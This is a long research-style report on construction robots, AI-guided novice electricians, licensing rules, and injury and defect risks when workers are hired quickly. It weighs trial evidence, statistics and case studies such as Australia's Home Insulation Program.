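Before electricians can hang cable trays in a data center, someone has to mark where the trays go and drill thousands of holes in the ceiling. Commercial robots can do both. Dusty Robotics makes a small wheeled robot that prints the layout on the floor from the building's digital plans. Hilti's Jaibot drills the ceiling holes. An operator drives it to the right area, a surveying instrument tracks its position, and the robot drills every hole within reach. These robots save electricians from tiring overhead work, but in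 most cases people still install the anchors, trays and cable.

Thibault (2026) reports in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that small machines like these, which repeat one task, have been the most successful construction robots for years. In a 2022 study of ten construction robots of various kinds, Brosque and Fischer found a median speedup of about 1.4 times, which is less than most manufacturers claim.

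### Welding pipelines

Mechanized welding is much older than the other technologies here, and pipeline contractors have used it since around 1970. A clamp inside the pipe lines up the two ends, and on large pipes it also carries several welding heads that make the first layer from the inside. Small carriages then travel around the outside on a steel band and add the remaining layers. An operator watches each arc and adjusts its position.

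The speed comes partly from dividing the work. Each station adds one or two layers and moves to the next joint, so several joints are under way at once. This suits a long, straight pipeline with hundreds of identical joints better than a gas plant, because a plant's pipe sizes vary, its joints are close to walls and other pipes, and setting up the machine can take longer than the weld. Welders also make most repairs and the final joints between pipeline sections by hand.

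More adaptable robots work mainly in pipe fabrication shops, where a motor turns the pipe under a welding arm. Turning the pipe keeps the weld in the easiest position, and a camera lets the robot follow small variations in the gap. Building more of a gas plant's piping in a shop would let robots do more of the welding.

### Why wiring is harder

Connecting one control cable to a relay panel takes many small steps. An electrician strips the outer jacket, separates the conductors, identifies and labels each one, and strips the ends without cutting any copper strands. The electrician then crimps on a metal sleeve, pushes it into the right terminal, tightens the screw and tugs on the wire. Much of this depends on touch. A wire bends differently each time, and a camera can't easily show whether it is fully inserted when a hand or another cable blocks the view.

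Tight space is a second difficulty. A robot arm built to lift solar panels is far too large to reach behind a terminal block in a full cabinet, while a small arm may be too weak for the thick power cables in the same room. On high-voltage cable, the worker must remove a thin semiconducting layer without scratching the insulation underneath, since even a small cut can start electrical discharges that destroy the cable months later.

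The geometry of bending conduit is simple, and computer-controlled machines already do it in prefabrication shops. To step a pipe sideways by 6 inches with two 30-degree bends, for example, an electrician marks the bends 12 inches apart, because the distance is the offset divided by the sine of the angle. The work is harder on site because an air duct may be 3 inches from where the drawings show it, so someone has to measure the real gap, choose a route and fit the pipe around whatever is there.

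Automation is easier in factories because they repeat the same design. Machines there cut, strip, label and crimp wires, but people usually still route the wires through the panel and connect them.

A high success rate in a demonstration can still be too low for construction. If a data center has 100,000 connections, a robot that gets 99% of them right leaves 1,000 bad ones, and at 99.9% it leaves 100. Some will pass the first tests and overheat later. Electricians make mistakes too, but a robot could record the force and torque of every connection, which would make bad ones easier to find. A contractor still needs evidence from thousands of connections before relying on those records.

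### Humanoids and general-purpose robots

There is stronger evidence that general-purpose robots can plug in connectors than that they can wire a building. In a 2025 study, Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained robot arms on tasks that included inserting a USB plug, clipping a cable into place and installing computer memory. After one to two and a half hours of practice with human corrections, the arms succeeded in all or nearly all test runs. The parts were small, the workspace was fixed, and the robots were tested on the same tasks they had practiced. Pre-terminated cable, which comes with connectors already attached, would make data center work more like these tasks.

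Humanoid robots had done little blue-collar work in the United States by August 2026, according to *Goldman Sachs says America's energy sector will need 500,000 more workers* (Burleigh, 2026). The article describes Tesla's Optimus doing early factory tasks in Tesla's own plants and humanoids inspecting a power facility in Guangzhou, China. Its forecast is for widespread commercial use between 2027 and 2029. None of its humanoid examples involves electrical installation, and there is still very little public evidence of a humanoid wiring power equipment for a paying customer.

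In one of the closest examples of paid work, West Japan Railway began using a robot in 2024 to maintain equipment around its overhead power lines. The robot has a large, humanlike upper body mounted on a truck, and it can lift 40 kilograms and work 12 meters above the ground. An operator sits in the truck, sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms with hand controls. The robot keeps people off ladders, but it still needs a skilled operator.

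Agreements to use robots are weaker evidence of what robots can do than completed work. The California startup RoboForce is developing a general-purpose robot to fasten solar panels as well as lift them. In 2024 it signed a memorandum to use its robots on a 1-gigawatt project with about 3 million panels, but it had not yet begun its first pilot projects in the spring of 2025, according to pv magazine's *Are robots coming for solar installer jobs?* (2025).

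### How optimists and skeptics read the record

Optimists point to how quickly the robots are improving. Maximo had installed just over 10 megawatts by March 2025 and 100 megawatts a year later. Luminous sent its robot 27 software updates during a month at Goorambat East, and each update can go to every other robot of the same model. AES says it has cut the time to train Maximo on a new panel from weeks to minutes. Investors seem convinced too. SoftBank backed a $200 million funding round for Gravis Robotics in August 2026, according to Thibault. That October, the Australian government offered up to A$32.3 million to Luminous and Built Robotics (*Australian-made PV installation and piling robots moving towards commercial-scale production*, 2026).

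Skeptics can point to missed targets. When Maximo had installed nearly 10 megawatts, AES said the robot would help build up to 5 gigawatts within three years. The 100 megawatts at Bellefield are 2% of that, and AES had originally hoped to install 100 megawatts in 2025. The law firm Hamilton Locke reports in *Reducing risk, boosting scale* that a robot made by the Chinese company Leapting placed nearly 10,000 panels in ten weeks at an Australian solar farm, which it calls 25% faster than manual crews. But that is about 200 panels per working day, less than a third of what Luminous says a crew of six can place, so the 25% figure probably covers only the hours when the robot was running.

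People in the industry also disagree about why robots are needed. RoboForce argues that young people no longer want these jobs and that robots must do the work instead. Managers at the farm where Leapting's robot worked told pv magazine that they had no serious trouble finding staff and chose robots mainly because panels were getting heavier. Oana Penu, director of the InnoEnergy Skills Institute, said in the same article that robots can position panels but can't wire, test or troubleshoot them, and that robots work best on large, flat sites.

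The optimists have the better case on heavy outdoor work, where several companies now have paying customers and performance is improving, though the fleet is still small. One robot installing 450 panels a shift for 250 shifts a year could install about 60 megawatts, so the 43.3 gigawatts of large solar farms forecast for the United States in 2026 would take more than 700 robots. The evidence better supports the skeptics on the work of electricians and relay technicians, whose shortage limits the construction of data centers and substations, because the robots in commercial use do little of that work.

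## Can AI guidance let inexperienced workers do skilled electrical work?

AI guidance could let beginners do more of the repetitive wiring on a construction site, as long as the power is off and someone can check the result. There is little evidence that it can replace training for work near live equipment, or for connections where mistakes stay hidden.

Robots can't yet do most wiring because it takes human hands. With AI guidance, a person would still do the manual work, but the AI would supply much of the knowledge. In the full version of the idea, a novice wears a camera, a microphone and a headset with a small display. The AI reads the drawings, recognizes the cabinet in front of the worker and highlights the next wire and its terminal. It then watches the worker make the connection and checks the result before moving on to the next step.

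*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, describes human work directed by AI as the first stage of an "industrial explosion", meaning self-reinforcing growth in physical production. It estimates that AI direction could make individual workers about twice as productive.

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson compare hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the job. Another suggests tests and repairs to a trained technician, who decides whether they make sense. The economists argue that a tool that supports a trained worker can be useful even if it makes mistakes, while one that replaces expertise has to be almost flawless. A headset that guides novice electricians would therefore have to be almost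 flawless, because a novice often can't tell when an instruction is wrong.

Skilled electrical work combines knowledge, diagnosis, hand skill and the ability to judge danger. AI guidance can supply some of these much better than others, as in this example of a motor that won't start.

| Part of the job | Example | What guidance can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Which terminals the motor's cables belong on | Most of it, if the drawings are right |
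| Diagnosis | Whether the fuse, the starter or the motor has failed | Much of it, if the worker measures in the right places |
| Hand skill | Replacing a wire and tightening it properly | Demonstrations and some correction, but not the feel of a tight connection |
| Judgment of danger | Noticing that a second supply still feeds the cabinet | Reminders, but a camera can't see voltage |

### Trials with headsets

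The trial closest to electrical construction, and one of the older ones, is *Comparing Human Factors for Augmented Reality Supported Single-User and Collaborative Repair Operations* (Aschenbrenner, Leutert and colleagues, 2019). The researchers asked 160 people to replace a motor controller in an industrial robot's electrical cabinet, which meant unplugging the cables and reconnecting everything correctly, with the power off. They divided the participants into 16 groups of ten, which used paper instructions, a tablet, a headset, a projector that displayed instructions on the equipment, or help from an expert.

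Augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what the worker sees, didn't bring inexperienced university students up to the level of technician apprentices. The 50 students, who had no experience of the task, made up to 14 errors each, while no apprentice working alone made more than four. The type of instructions made no significant difference among the students. Among the 50 apprentices who worked alone, those with paper instructions were significantly faster than those with headsets or projectors. The apprentices already did similar repairs regularly and said they didn't need so much guidance.

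The other 60 apprentices had help from an expert. The fastest group had an expert who could draw on the equipment with a projector. A remote expert can see a cable in the wrong socket but, as Aschenbrenner and colleagues point out, can't tell whether a plug is loose. The headsets in this trial were crude by 2026 standards, but a better display still wouldn't let the expert detect a loose plug.

More recent results are better for inexperienced workers. *New workers or new tasks*, a study published in May 2026, compared an augmented-reality headset with instructions on a desktop computer as 34 professional naval maintenance workers completed 3,128 small tasks. They worked faster with the headset, and the gain was largest for inexperienced workers and when people switched between types of task. But the study recommends more thorough training with written instructions if workers will later have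 to work without the headset.

Experienced workers can gain too. *Evaluating Digital Work Instructions with Augmented Reality versus Paper-based Documents* (Eversberg and Lambrecht, 2023) found that ten metalworkers repaired turbine blades 21% faster with digital instructions and augmented reality than with paper. The best-known result for wiring is much weaker evidence, because it comes from one technician and was published by Magid Abraham, whose company sold the software, and Marco Annunziata. They wrote in Harvard Business Review in 2017 that a headset had improved a General Electric technician's performance by 34% on wiring a wind turbine's control box.

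For repetitive jobs, workers may need the headset only briefly. *Augmenting Learning with Augmented Reality* (2023) describes a trial in which people assembled part of a marine engine. They took about as long with a headset as with paper instructions, but most headset users said they no longer needed the device after two or three rounds. A data center crew that mounts hundreds of identical panels might therefore share a few headsets among its newest members.

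Most of these systems display prepared instructions and don't check the work. *Integrative Object and Pose to Task Detection* (2020) tested one that checks the work by tracking the worker's movements and tools. A third of users completed the task without an error when the guidance was on, compared with about a tenth when it was off.

Very little trial evidence exists on modern AI assistants in the manual trades. A registered German trial of generative AI with final-year apprentices, *New Technologies and Productivity*, covers two IT occupations and a clerical one. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of research on smart glasses, recommends that trials measure separately whether people can finish a task, remember it later and do it without the glasses. Finishing the task matters most to a contractor in a hurry, but whether novices learn matters more for the supply of electricians.

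### A test in a biology laboratory

The strongest evidence on whether AI helps novices do hands-on work comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) had completed a core set of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

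This doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. On one task, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish.

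An electrical novice with a headset would have some advantages over the participants in this trial. The participants had to work out the procedures and choose the materials themselves, while a contractor would give the novice drawings, tools and parts. They could send photos to the AI, but it didn't watch them work, and 40% never sent any. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so a system that shows the right demonstration at the right moment might do better than a chatbot. But the participants could also repeat each task as often as they liked, while a novice who touches a live conductor could be killed on the first attempt.

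Later models would probably have helped more on the tasks where the 2025 models recommended the wrong materials, but it is less clear that they would improve hand skills. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult without a mentor. Some manual skills may be easier to learn from videos than experienced workers assume.

The trial also shows that a model's test scores poorly predict what a novice can do with its help. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from AI because they notice wrong answers and know what to ask next.

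### Reading codes and diagrams, and watching the work

Even so, an AI can't guide workers well if it can't read the rules or the drawings. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire code, which, like the electrical code, is full of conditions and exceptions. Commercial models got about 80% to 90% of multiple-choice questions right. On open-ended questions, the kind that nearly always come up on a construction site, experts rated the models' accuracy at 50% to 70% and found major problems in most answers.

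Wiring diagrams are harder for AI than many other technical drawings. *Enginuity* (2026) tested four models on diagrams from US military manuals. On average, they identified 62% of the items in 26 wiring diagrams, compared with 79% to 84% in drawings of parts and assemblies. Parts drawings usually number each item, while in a wiring diagram the model must read the labels on wires and connectors. *Circuit-MLLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, often struggled to follow connections where many lines ran close together, and that a specialized model did better.

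Contractors can avoid part of this problem by giving the AI a list of every wire and its two terminals, which the software engineers use to design a control panel can usually export. The AI then doesn't have to trace lines in a picture. This works well for new panels, but in an old substation the list may not match the wiring in the cabinet.

Fault diagnosis requires understanding how a circuit behaves as well as what it contains. In *CircuitSense* (2025), commercial models scored more than 85% on recognizing components and connections but less than 19% on deriving equations and analyzing circuits. Models have become far better at mathematics since then, so the second score is probably out of date. Finding a fault in real equipment still takes measurements, often with the power on, so even with correct AI guidance on where to put the meter's probes, a novice would often face the dangers of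 working in a live cabinet.

Live checking is the least proven part of the proposal. *Omni-Life* (2026), a test of assistants that respond to video in real time, includes a case in which a user building a toy excavator asked for a warning if anything went wrong. The user put the arm on backward, and the assistant, DuplexOmni, said nothing. This is one failure by one system, but it is worrying because a novice would take silence to mean that the work was correct.

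### What contractors use today

The commercial tools mostly help people who already know the trade. Schneider Electric's Electrician's Assistant lets technicians upload pictures of equipment and suggests what to check, based on problems that experienced electricians have documented. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the tool halved the average time engineers took to write maintenance reports, but this is little evidence that a beginner could do the repair.

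Contracting Business' *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Accelerates Across Skilled Trades, ServiceTitan Reports* (2025) found that 46% of more than 1,000 contractors were using or trying AI. The survey was by ServiceTitan, which sells software to contractors. Contractor's *AI Adoption Accelerates in Skilled Trades, Driving Efficiency and Growth* puts use at 59% for administration and 39% for field operations. These are probably shares of the firms that use AI, since 59% is more than the 46% who use it at all. If so, about 18% of contractors were using it in the field, and some of that may be scheduling rather than help with the work itself. Utilities have tried headsets that let an expert in an office see what a field crew sees, but they rarely publish measured results.

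In a global survey of 1,000 skilled-trade workers, fixing mistakes was the use of AI on the job that respondents wanted most, and nearly half said that jobs in their field needed rework at least sometimes (Plumbing & Mechanical's *New Survey Reveals the Job Tradespeople Most Want AI to Solve* (2026)). The economist Christopher Stanton told ServiceMag that AI could prepare a newer technician for a specific task just before they do it. Stanton also suggested that this may work better than long training programs, but called that idea speculative. Acemoglu is more doubtful about today's products, arguing that general-purpose models aren't designed for the specific situations electricians face, according to MIT Sloan.

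### One job: terminating a medium-voltage cable

Suppose a novice has to prepare the end of a new 15,000-volt cable, attach it to switchgear and help test it. The cable has a conductor at its center, surrounded by several millimeters of plastic insulation, a thin semiconducting layer, a metal shield and a jacket. The semiconducting layer and the shield keep the electric field even. Where the installer cuts them back, the field concentrates at the edge, so a special sleeve has to cover that edge in exactly the right position.

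| Step | How guidance could help | How a guided novice could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the circuit and confirm it is dead | Show each step in order and read the labels | Test the wrong cable or miss a second source of power, which could be fatal |
| Cut back the jacket and shield | Display the lengths and check them | Cut too deep and damage the layers below |
| Remove the semiconducting layer | Show the tool setting and look for scratches | Nick the insulation or leave a conductive trace that the camera can't see |
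| Crimp on the metal connector | Check the tool and count the crimps | Leave the conductor only partly inserted |
| Clean the insulation and fit the sleeve | Check the sleeve's position | Wipe conductive dirt onto the insulation or trap air under the sleeve |
| Bolt the cable on and ground the shield | Record the reading on the torque wrench | Leave the shield poorly grounded, so that it carries a dangerous voltage |
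| Apply a high test voltage | Set the voltage and interpret the result | Leave the far end unguarded or touch the cable before discharging it, which could be fatal |

The final test doesn't catch every mistake. Crews often apply a slowly alternating voltage well above the normal operating level for half an hour or more. A badly damaged cable will fail, but one with a shallow cut may pass. A partial discharge test, which detects tiny sparks in the insulation, finds more of these defects, but it needs someone who can tell the sparks from electrical noise.

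Even a few steps that the AI can't check make a faulty termination much more likely. If a termination has 20 steps and a novice gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the AI catches 80% of the mistakes in time to fix them, each step goes right 99% of the time, and the chance rises to 82%. But if the camera can't check five of the steps, the chance falls to 67%. A three-phase circuit made of three separate cables has six ends, so at that rate the chance that all six are sound would be 9%.

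Practice would improve these odds. A novice could spend a few weeks making terminations on scrap cable, which an expert then cuts open to check. AI guidance would probably shorten that practice but can't safely replace it, because nobody can inspect the insulation once the sleeve is on.

### Who may do the work, and who answers for it

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, requires qualified employees who build power lines and substations to be able to identify live parts, determine their voltage and keep the required distance from them. Under its rules for utilities, nobody counts as qualified without training in these skills, and employers must check on workers through supervision and regular inspections (OSHA). Employers must also confirm and document that each person can work safely, for example by watching them or giving them a test, according to Electrical Contractor's *An education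 in safety*. A worker who follows a headset's instructions without these skills is therefore still unqualified.

The rules are less strict for trainees. ISHN's *Who is a qualified worker* cites a note in OSHA's rules that treats trainees as qualified for tasks they have shown they can do safely, if a qualified person supervises them directly. An AI isn't a person, so it can't be that supervisor. It is less clear whether a human expert watching by video could be, but someone in an office can't pull a trainee away from a live part. OSHA also requires at least two qualified employees for some work on exposed live lines (*Clarification of the 1910.269 requirement*, 2003), so a lineworker getting AI guidance through a headset would still need a human partner for that work.

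State rules on licenses and supervision are a separate obstacle, because they apply even when the power is off. The contractor usually takes out the permit, and a local inspector approves the result. In a substation, the commissioning lead signs for the tests. An AI could give these people photos and torque readings for every connection, which would make their checks faster and more thorough, but they would still have to approve the work.

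The contractor would probably also bear most of the liability. An employer can't pass its safety duties to a software supplier, and the project's owner will normally expect the contractor to repair defective work. If the AI gave a wrong instruction, the contractor could try to recover the cost from the supplier, but software contracts often limit such claims. Courts have had few chances to decide how to divide the blame. Until they settle this, insurers may be cautious about covering novices who do work that normally requires a license.

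Acemoglu and colleagues want looser licensing rules so that junior workers with better tools can do more of the work senior workers do now. They point out that existing rules also protect established workers from competition. Their case is weak for medium-voltage cable but strong for mounting and wiring identical panels with the power off, where an electrician can test every connection before anyone turns the power on.

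If states adopted narrow certificates like China's, they could begin with a short list of tasks on de-energized equipment and let each journeyman supervise more AI-guided helpers. The reduction in journeymen needed, estimated earlier at up to 40% with three helpers each instead of one, would depend on how much of the day journeymen spent correcting the helpers' work.

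## What happens to accidents and defects when inexperienced workers are hired fast?

Beginners get hurt more often than experienced workers, and some of their mistakes stay hidden until the equipment carries a heavy load. But injury rates in American construction fell in 2025, during the data center boom, so national figures don't show that fast hiring has made sites more dangerous. Nobody publishes comparable figures for data centers alone, or for the quality of their electrical work.

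### How electricians and lineworkers die

Electricians have a higher rate of fatal work injuries than American workers overall, but a lower rate than many other construction trades. The table uses 2024 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*.

| Occupation | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 53 | 5.3 |
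| Plumbers, pipefitters and pipelayers | 47 | 6.9 |
| Lineworkers | 21 | 13.8 |
| Construction laborers | 334 | 15.8 |
| Construction helpers | 18 | 35.8 |
| All workers | | 3.3 |

The fatality rate for helpers is nearly seven times the rate for electricians, which is worrying because contractors could ease the shortage by hiring more helpers. However, the helper rate covers helpers in every trade and is based on only 18 deaths, so it is a poor guide to the risk of pulling cable in a data center.

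Between 2015 and 2019, 384 electricians died at work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians, 2015‐2019*. About 36% of the deaths were in a category that includes electric shock, 27% came from falls, slips and trips, and 22% from transportation incidents. Electricity causes a larger share of deaths among lineworkers. Schwarz and Drudi (2018), in *Workplace hazards facing line installers and repairers*, attributed 62 of 131 deaths between 2011 and 2015 (47%) to electricity, 30% to transportation incidents and 16% to falls.

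Most people who die from electricity at work are not electrical workers. The Electrical Safety Foundation International's *Workplace Injury & Fatality Statistics* (2026) counts 1,607 such deaths in federal accident reports from 2011 to 2024, 1,163 of them in non-electrical occupations. Overhead power lines caused 57% of those 1,163 deaths. A contractor that hires laborers and truck drivers quickly therefore has to teach them about power lines, even if they never touch the wiring.

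Experienced crews also have accidents with power lines. In August 2025, a crew in Seminole, Florida, was replacing a utility pole when it touched a live transmission line, killing one lineworker and seriously injuring two other people, according to Construction Owners' *OSHA Cites Contractor After Fatal Electrocution* (2026).

### Electric shock and arc flash

Workers can see an open edge or hear an excavator, but they can't tell by looking whether a cable is live. About a tenth of an amp through the chest can stop the heart from pumping. Lighting in American commercial buildings often runs at 277 volts. If a grounded person with a body resistance of 1,000 ohms touches a conductor at that voltage, about 0.28 amps flows through them, which is far too little to trip a 20-amp breaker.

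In May 2025, a 23-year-old electrician trainee in Kentucky died from contact with a live wire while installing new wiring in a commercial building. The employer had a formal safety program, but *Electrician Trainee Fatally Electrocuted at Commercial Job Site* (2026), a report from the state's injury research center, KIPRC, lists failure to isolate the power among the causes.

An arc flash is an explosion of hot gas and molten metal that occurs when current jumps through the air, for example after someone drops a tool across two conductors. It can burn people several feet away, and a relay that trips too slowly makes the burns worse. Excluding deaths caused by overhead lines, the Electrical Safety Foundation International attributes only 2% of electrical deaths to arc flash. Deaths understate the danger because many victims survive with severe burns.

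### The first months in a job

The risk of injury is highest soon after a worker starts a job. In a 2013 study of compensation claims in Ontario, Morassaei and colleagues found that workers in their first month had lost-time injuries at about three times the rate of those with more than a year in the job. The Italian study *Job tenure and work injuries* also found that risk fell with time in the job, most clearly among people under 30. The pattern remained after adjustment for industry, company size, region and country of birth.

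If the Ontario ratio applied to construction, fast hiring would raise a site's average injury rate. Suppose 5% of workers are normally in their first month, and a hiring surge raises this to 20%. If new workers have three times the injury risk of everyone else, injuries per worker rise by 27%.

Some of the most striking figures on new workers are hard to interpret because they are shares of accidents rather than accident rates. A 2026 review, *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, cites a finding from Bhutan that 67% of accidents happened to people employed for less than a month. That doesn't show how risky the first month was unless we know how many workers were new. In data from Schwarz and Drudi, people in their first year with an employer had about a third of all American injuries that caused lost workdays in 2015, but only 9% of those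 among electrical and telecommunications line installers, probably because few of the installers were new.

The Italian study found that previous experience protected workers over 30, so a journeyman who arrives at a new site is probably safer than a recruit who has never worked in construction. However, a mining study, *The Impact of Job, Site, and Industry Experience on Worker Health*, notes that even the largest meta-analyses on experience and safety have had mixed findings.

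Insurers already expect more injuries among new workers at data centers. In *Why insurers are watching the workforce behind AI data center construction*, Snape (2026) reports that James Savage, head of construction casualty at Zurich North America, said compensation data consistently show higher injury rates in workers' first year. Savage was describing a known risk and did not report a measured increase on data center projects.

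### Australia's Home Insulation Program

Australia's Home Insulation Program shows how dangerous rapid hiring can be even when the work is simple. The government launched the A$2.7 billion program in February 2009 to support the economy during the financial crisis, and paid companies to insulate ceilings. The number of insulation businesses grew from a few hundred to several thousand within months, and they insulated more than a million homes before the program ended a year later.

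Officials first planned to require training for every installer, but later decided to require it only for supervisors. Other workers needed only a general construction safety course. Crikey, an Australian news site, reported that South Australia was the only state that licensed insulation installers.

Four young men died. Matthew Fuller, 25, and Mitchell Sweeney, 22, were each installing reflective foil, which conducts electricity, when metal staples pierced live cables. Rueben Barnes, 16, died from an electric shock while laying fiberglass in a ceiling where damaged wiring had made metal parts live. Marcus Wilson, 19, died from heat exhaustion. The government banned metal staples in November 2009, after Fuller's death, but allowed foil until Sweeney died in February 2010.

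Even if 20,000 people had worked on the program for a full year, three electrical deaths would be a rate of 15 per 100,000 workers, about five times the average of 2.89 among American electricians between 2011 and 2024.

The evidence on fires is less clear. Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures* links the program to 224 house fires, or about 2 for every 10,000 homes. Austin's *HIP Royal Commission submission (Part 5)* cites a finding by Australia's national science agency that fires per 100,000 installations fell substantially during the program. Austin was defending the program, but the claim could still be right, because the total number of fires can rise even as each installation becomes safer. However, the Australian National Audit Office reported in 2010 that nearly 30% of inspected homes had some deficiency, ranging from minor faults to serious safety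 risks.

A Royal Commission under Ian Hanger identified seven failings in the program's design and execution, and concluded in 2014 that the deaths were avoidable. SafetyAtWorkBlog's *HIP Royal Commission* reports that Hanger called it "grossly negligent" to encourage inexperienced young people to install conductive material where wiring might be defective. Hanger also rejected the argument that only employers were responsible for safety. According to The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws*, another major flaw was offering an easy rebate and leaving oversight largely to start-up companies.

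Much of the danger came from old wiring that the installers couldn't see or assess. Existing substations have the same problem, but new data centers don't until crews connect the power.

### Defects that testing finds and misses

The best public data on installation defects comes from solar and battery projects. Clean Energy Associates, which inspects equipment for buyers, found major safety problems in 97% of the more than 600 rooftop solar systems it inspected. The share among all rooftop systems is probably lower, because some owners may have ordered inspections because they suspected trouble. Large solar farms differ from rooftop systems, and little comparable public data exists for them.

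In 2024, the research institute EPRI, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the software company TWAICE studied 81 battery failures. Only 26 had enough information to assign a cause. The most common root cause was integration, assembly and construction, with roughly a third of those 26. But failures relative to installed capacity fell by 97% between 2018 and 2023, even though the industry was growing very fast.

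No comparable audit covers electrical work in data centers. The Uptime Institute's surveys regularly find that power problems are the leading cause of serious data center outages, but they don't show how many of those problems began with an installation mistake.

Testing is best at catching defects that have an immediate effect. A rushed crew could repeat the defects below across many panels or cables.

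| Defect | What usually finds it | How it can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wire on the wrong terminal | Wiring check and functional test | The circuit operates only in an emergency that nobody tested |
| Loose bolted joint | Torque check, resistance test or thermal camera | The load is too light to heat it |
| Nick in cable insulation | High-voltage or partial discharge test | The cut is shallow and grows over years |
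| Solar connectors from different makers | Visual inspection | They fit together, but heat and moisture slowly damage the contact |
| Poor seal on an outdoor cabinet | Inspection | Water enters only after months of weather |

Heat in a joint rises with the square of the current, so loose joints are easy to miss when the current is low. A bad joint with a resistance of 200 millionths of an ohm gives off 800 watts at 2,000 amps, but only 8 watts at 200 amps. A thermal camera may show nothing unusual in a new data hall running at a tenth of its full load. Many data centers avoid this problem by connecting load banks, large electric heaters that simulate the servers' electrical load, before opening.

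### Whether rates have risen

Construction recorded 2.0 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2025, down from 2.2 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). The rate for utilities fell from 1.9 to 1.7, and the number of cases fell in both industries. Construction deaths fell by 41 in 2024, to 1,034, Construction Dive reported, but the 2025 figures are not out yet.

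Electrical injuries may have become more common. Across all industries, 5,180 nonfatal electrical injuries led to lost workdays in 2023 and 2024, according to the Electrical Safety Foundation International, 59% more than in the previous two years. Employment grew far less, so the injury rate must have risen too. Part of the increase may be a recovery from an unusually low period, because the count had fallen by 21% in 2021 and 2022. The government also changed how it classifies injuries in 2023. The figures don't separate out injuries at data centers.

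Some of the most detailed public records of accidents at a large AI data center come from a site in Abilene, Texas. Chow (2026), in *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, found federal reports of three workers who broke their legs there in 2025. An excavator pinned one, another fell from a ladder, and 1,400 pounds of glass fell on the third. The glass contractor wrote that its employees had been "in a rush". None of the three accidents involved electricity. One electrician told Chow that standards for work quality were lower there than at other sites.

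Oracle says the recorded injury rate at the Abilene site is about 2.5 times lower than the industry norm, but it declined to give Chow the data. Workers have put in nearly 20 million hours there, according to *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, an Oracle blog post (Souders, 2026). At the 2025 construction rate, that would mean about 200 recorded injuries and illnesses, so Oracle's claim implies roughly 80. Chow cites a 2004 study that estimated official injury logs missed between 33% and 69% of cases. National figures also miss cases, so underreporting would explain Oracle's lower rate only if contractors in Abilene left out a larger share of injuries than contractors elsewhere.

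Engineering News-Record's *Data Center Building Boom Brings New Spotlight to Safety* reports that labor shortages and high turnover can strain safety practices at data center projects. This report and the electricians' complaints are reasons to watch the sites closely, but they don't establish that the sites' injury rate is above average.

### When rework cancels the extra hands

Hiring beginners speeds up a project only if their work saves more time than their mistakes waste. Suppose a contractor has 100 experienced electricians, who get 2% of their work wrong, and hires 50 novices who work half as fast. The novices raise the crew's capacity by 25%. If fixing a defect takes *k* times as long as the original task, each percentage point that the crew's defect rate rises above 2% adds *k* hours of rework for every 100 hours of original work.

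The crew's gain disappears when its overall defect rate reaches:

d′ = d(1 + g) + g/k

Here d is the original defect rate (2%) and g is the gain in capacity (25%). If a repair takes ten times as long as the task, the limit is 5%. Novices do a fifth of the work, so if the electricians' defect rate stayed at 2%, novices would have to get 17% of their work wrong to reach this limit.

| Time to fix a defect, compared with the original task | Gain in finished work if novices get 10% wrong | Novice defect rate that cancels the gain |
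|---|---|---|
| Same | 23% | Can't happen |
| 3 times | 20% | 46% |
| 10 times | 10% | 17% |
| 20 times | 2% | 11% |

Repair time therefore matters as much as the number of mistakes. A defect that is quick to fix on the day of the work can take many times longer to fix once other trades have built around it, as happened at Vogtle.

Supervision also takes time. If each novice takes up 20% of an electrician's day, the crew's capacity rises by only 15%. If repairing a mistake takes 20 times as long as the original task, novices cancel that gain when they get 7% of their work wrong. The safe error rate is below 7%, because this calculation leaves out injuries, as well as defects that nobody finds before the equipment enters service.

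### What reduces the risk

Supervision is most useful when an experienced worker is close enough to correct a beginner. The 2026 review of young workers' injuries cites Canadian research in which apprentices often sidestepped safety rules to keep up with production, unless experienced colleagues showed them how to work safely and productively. In Australia's insulation program, nominal supervision by a trained person wasn't enough.

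Prefabrication reduces electrical deaths more clearly than it reduces injuries overall. Between 2011 and 2024, electricity killed an average of 0.06 per 100,000 workers in manufacturing and 0.73 per 100,000 in construction, according to the Electrical Safety Foundation International. The difference partly reflects the kinds of work in each industry, but factory workers can also wire most equipment before anyone connects it to power.

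Electrical equipment factories recorded 1.7 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2025, compared with 2.2 for all specialty trade contractors, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Number and rate of nonfatal work injuries in detailed private industries*. The gap between these factories and electrical contractors alone is probably smaller. EC&M's *BLS Announces Electrical Workers’ Share of Specialty Contractor Injuries/Illnesses* put electrical contractors' rate of injuries and illnesses at 1.8 in 2021, compared with 2.8 for all specialty trades.

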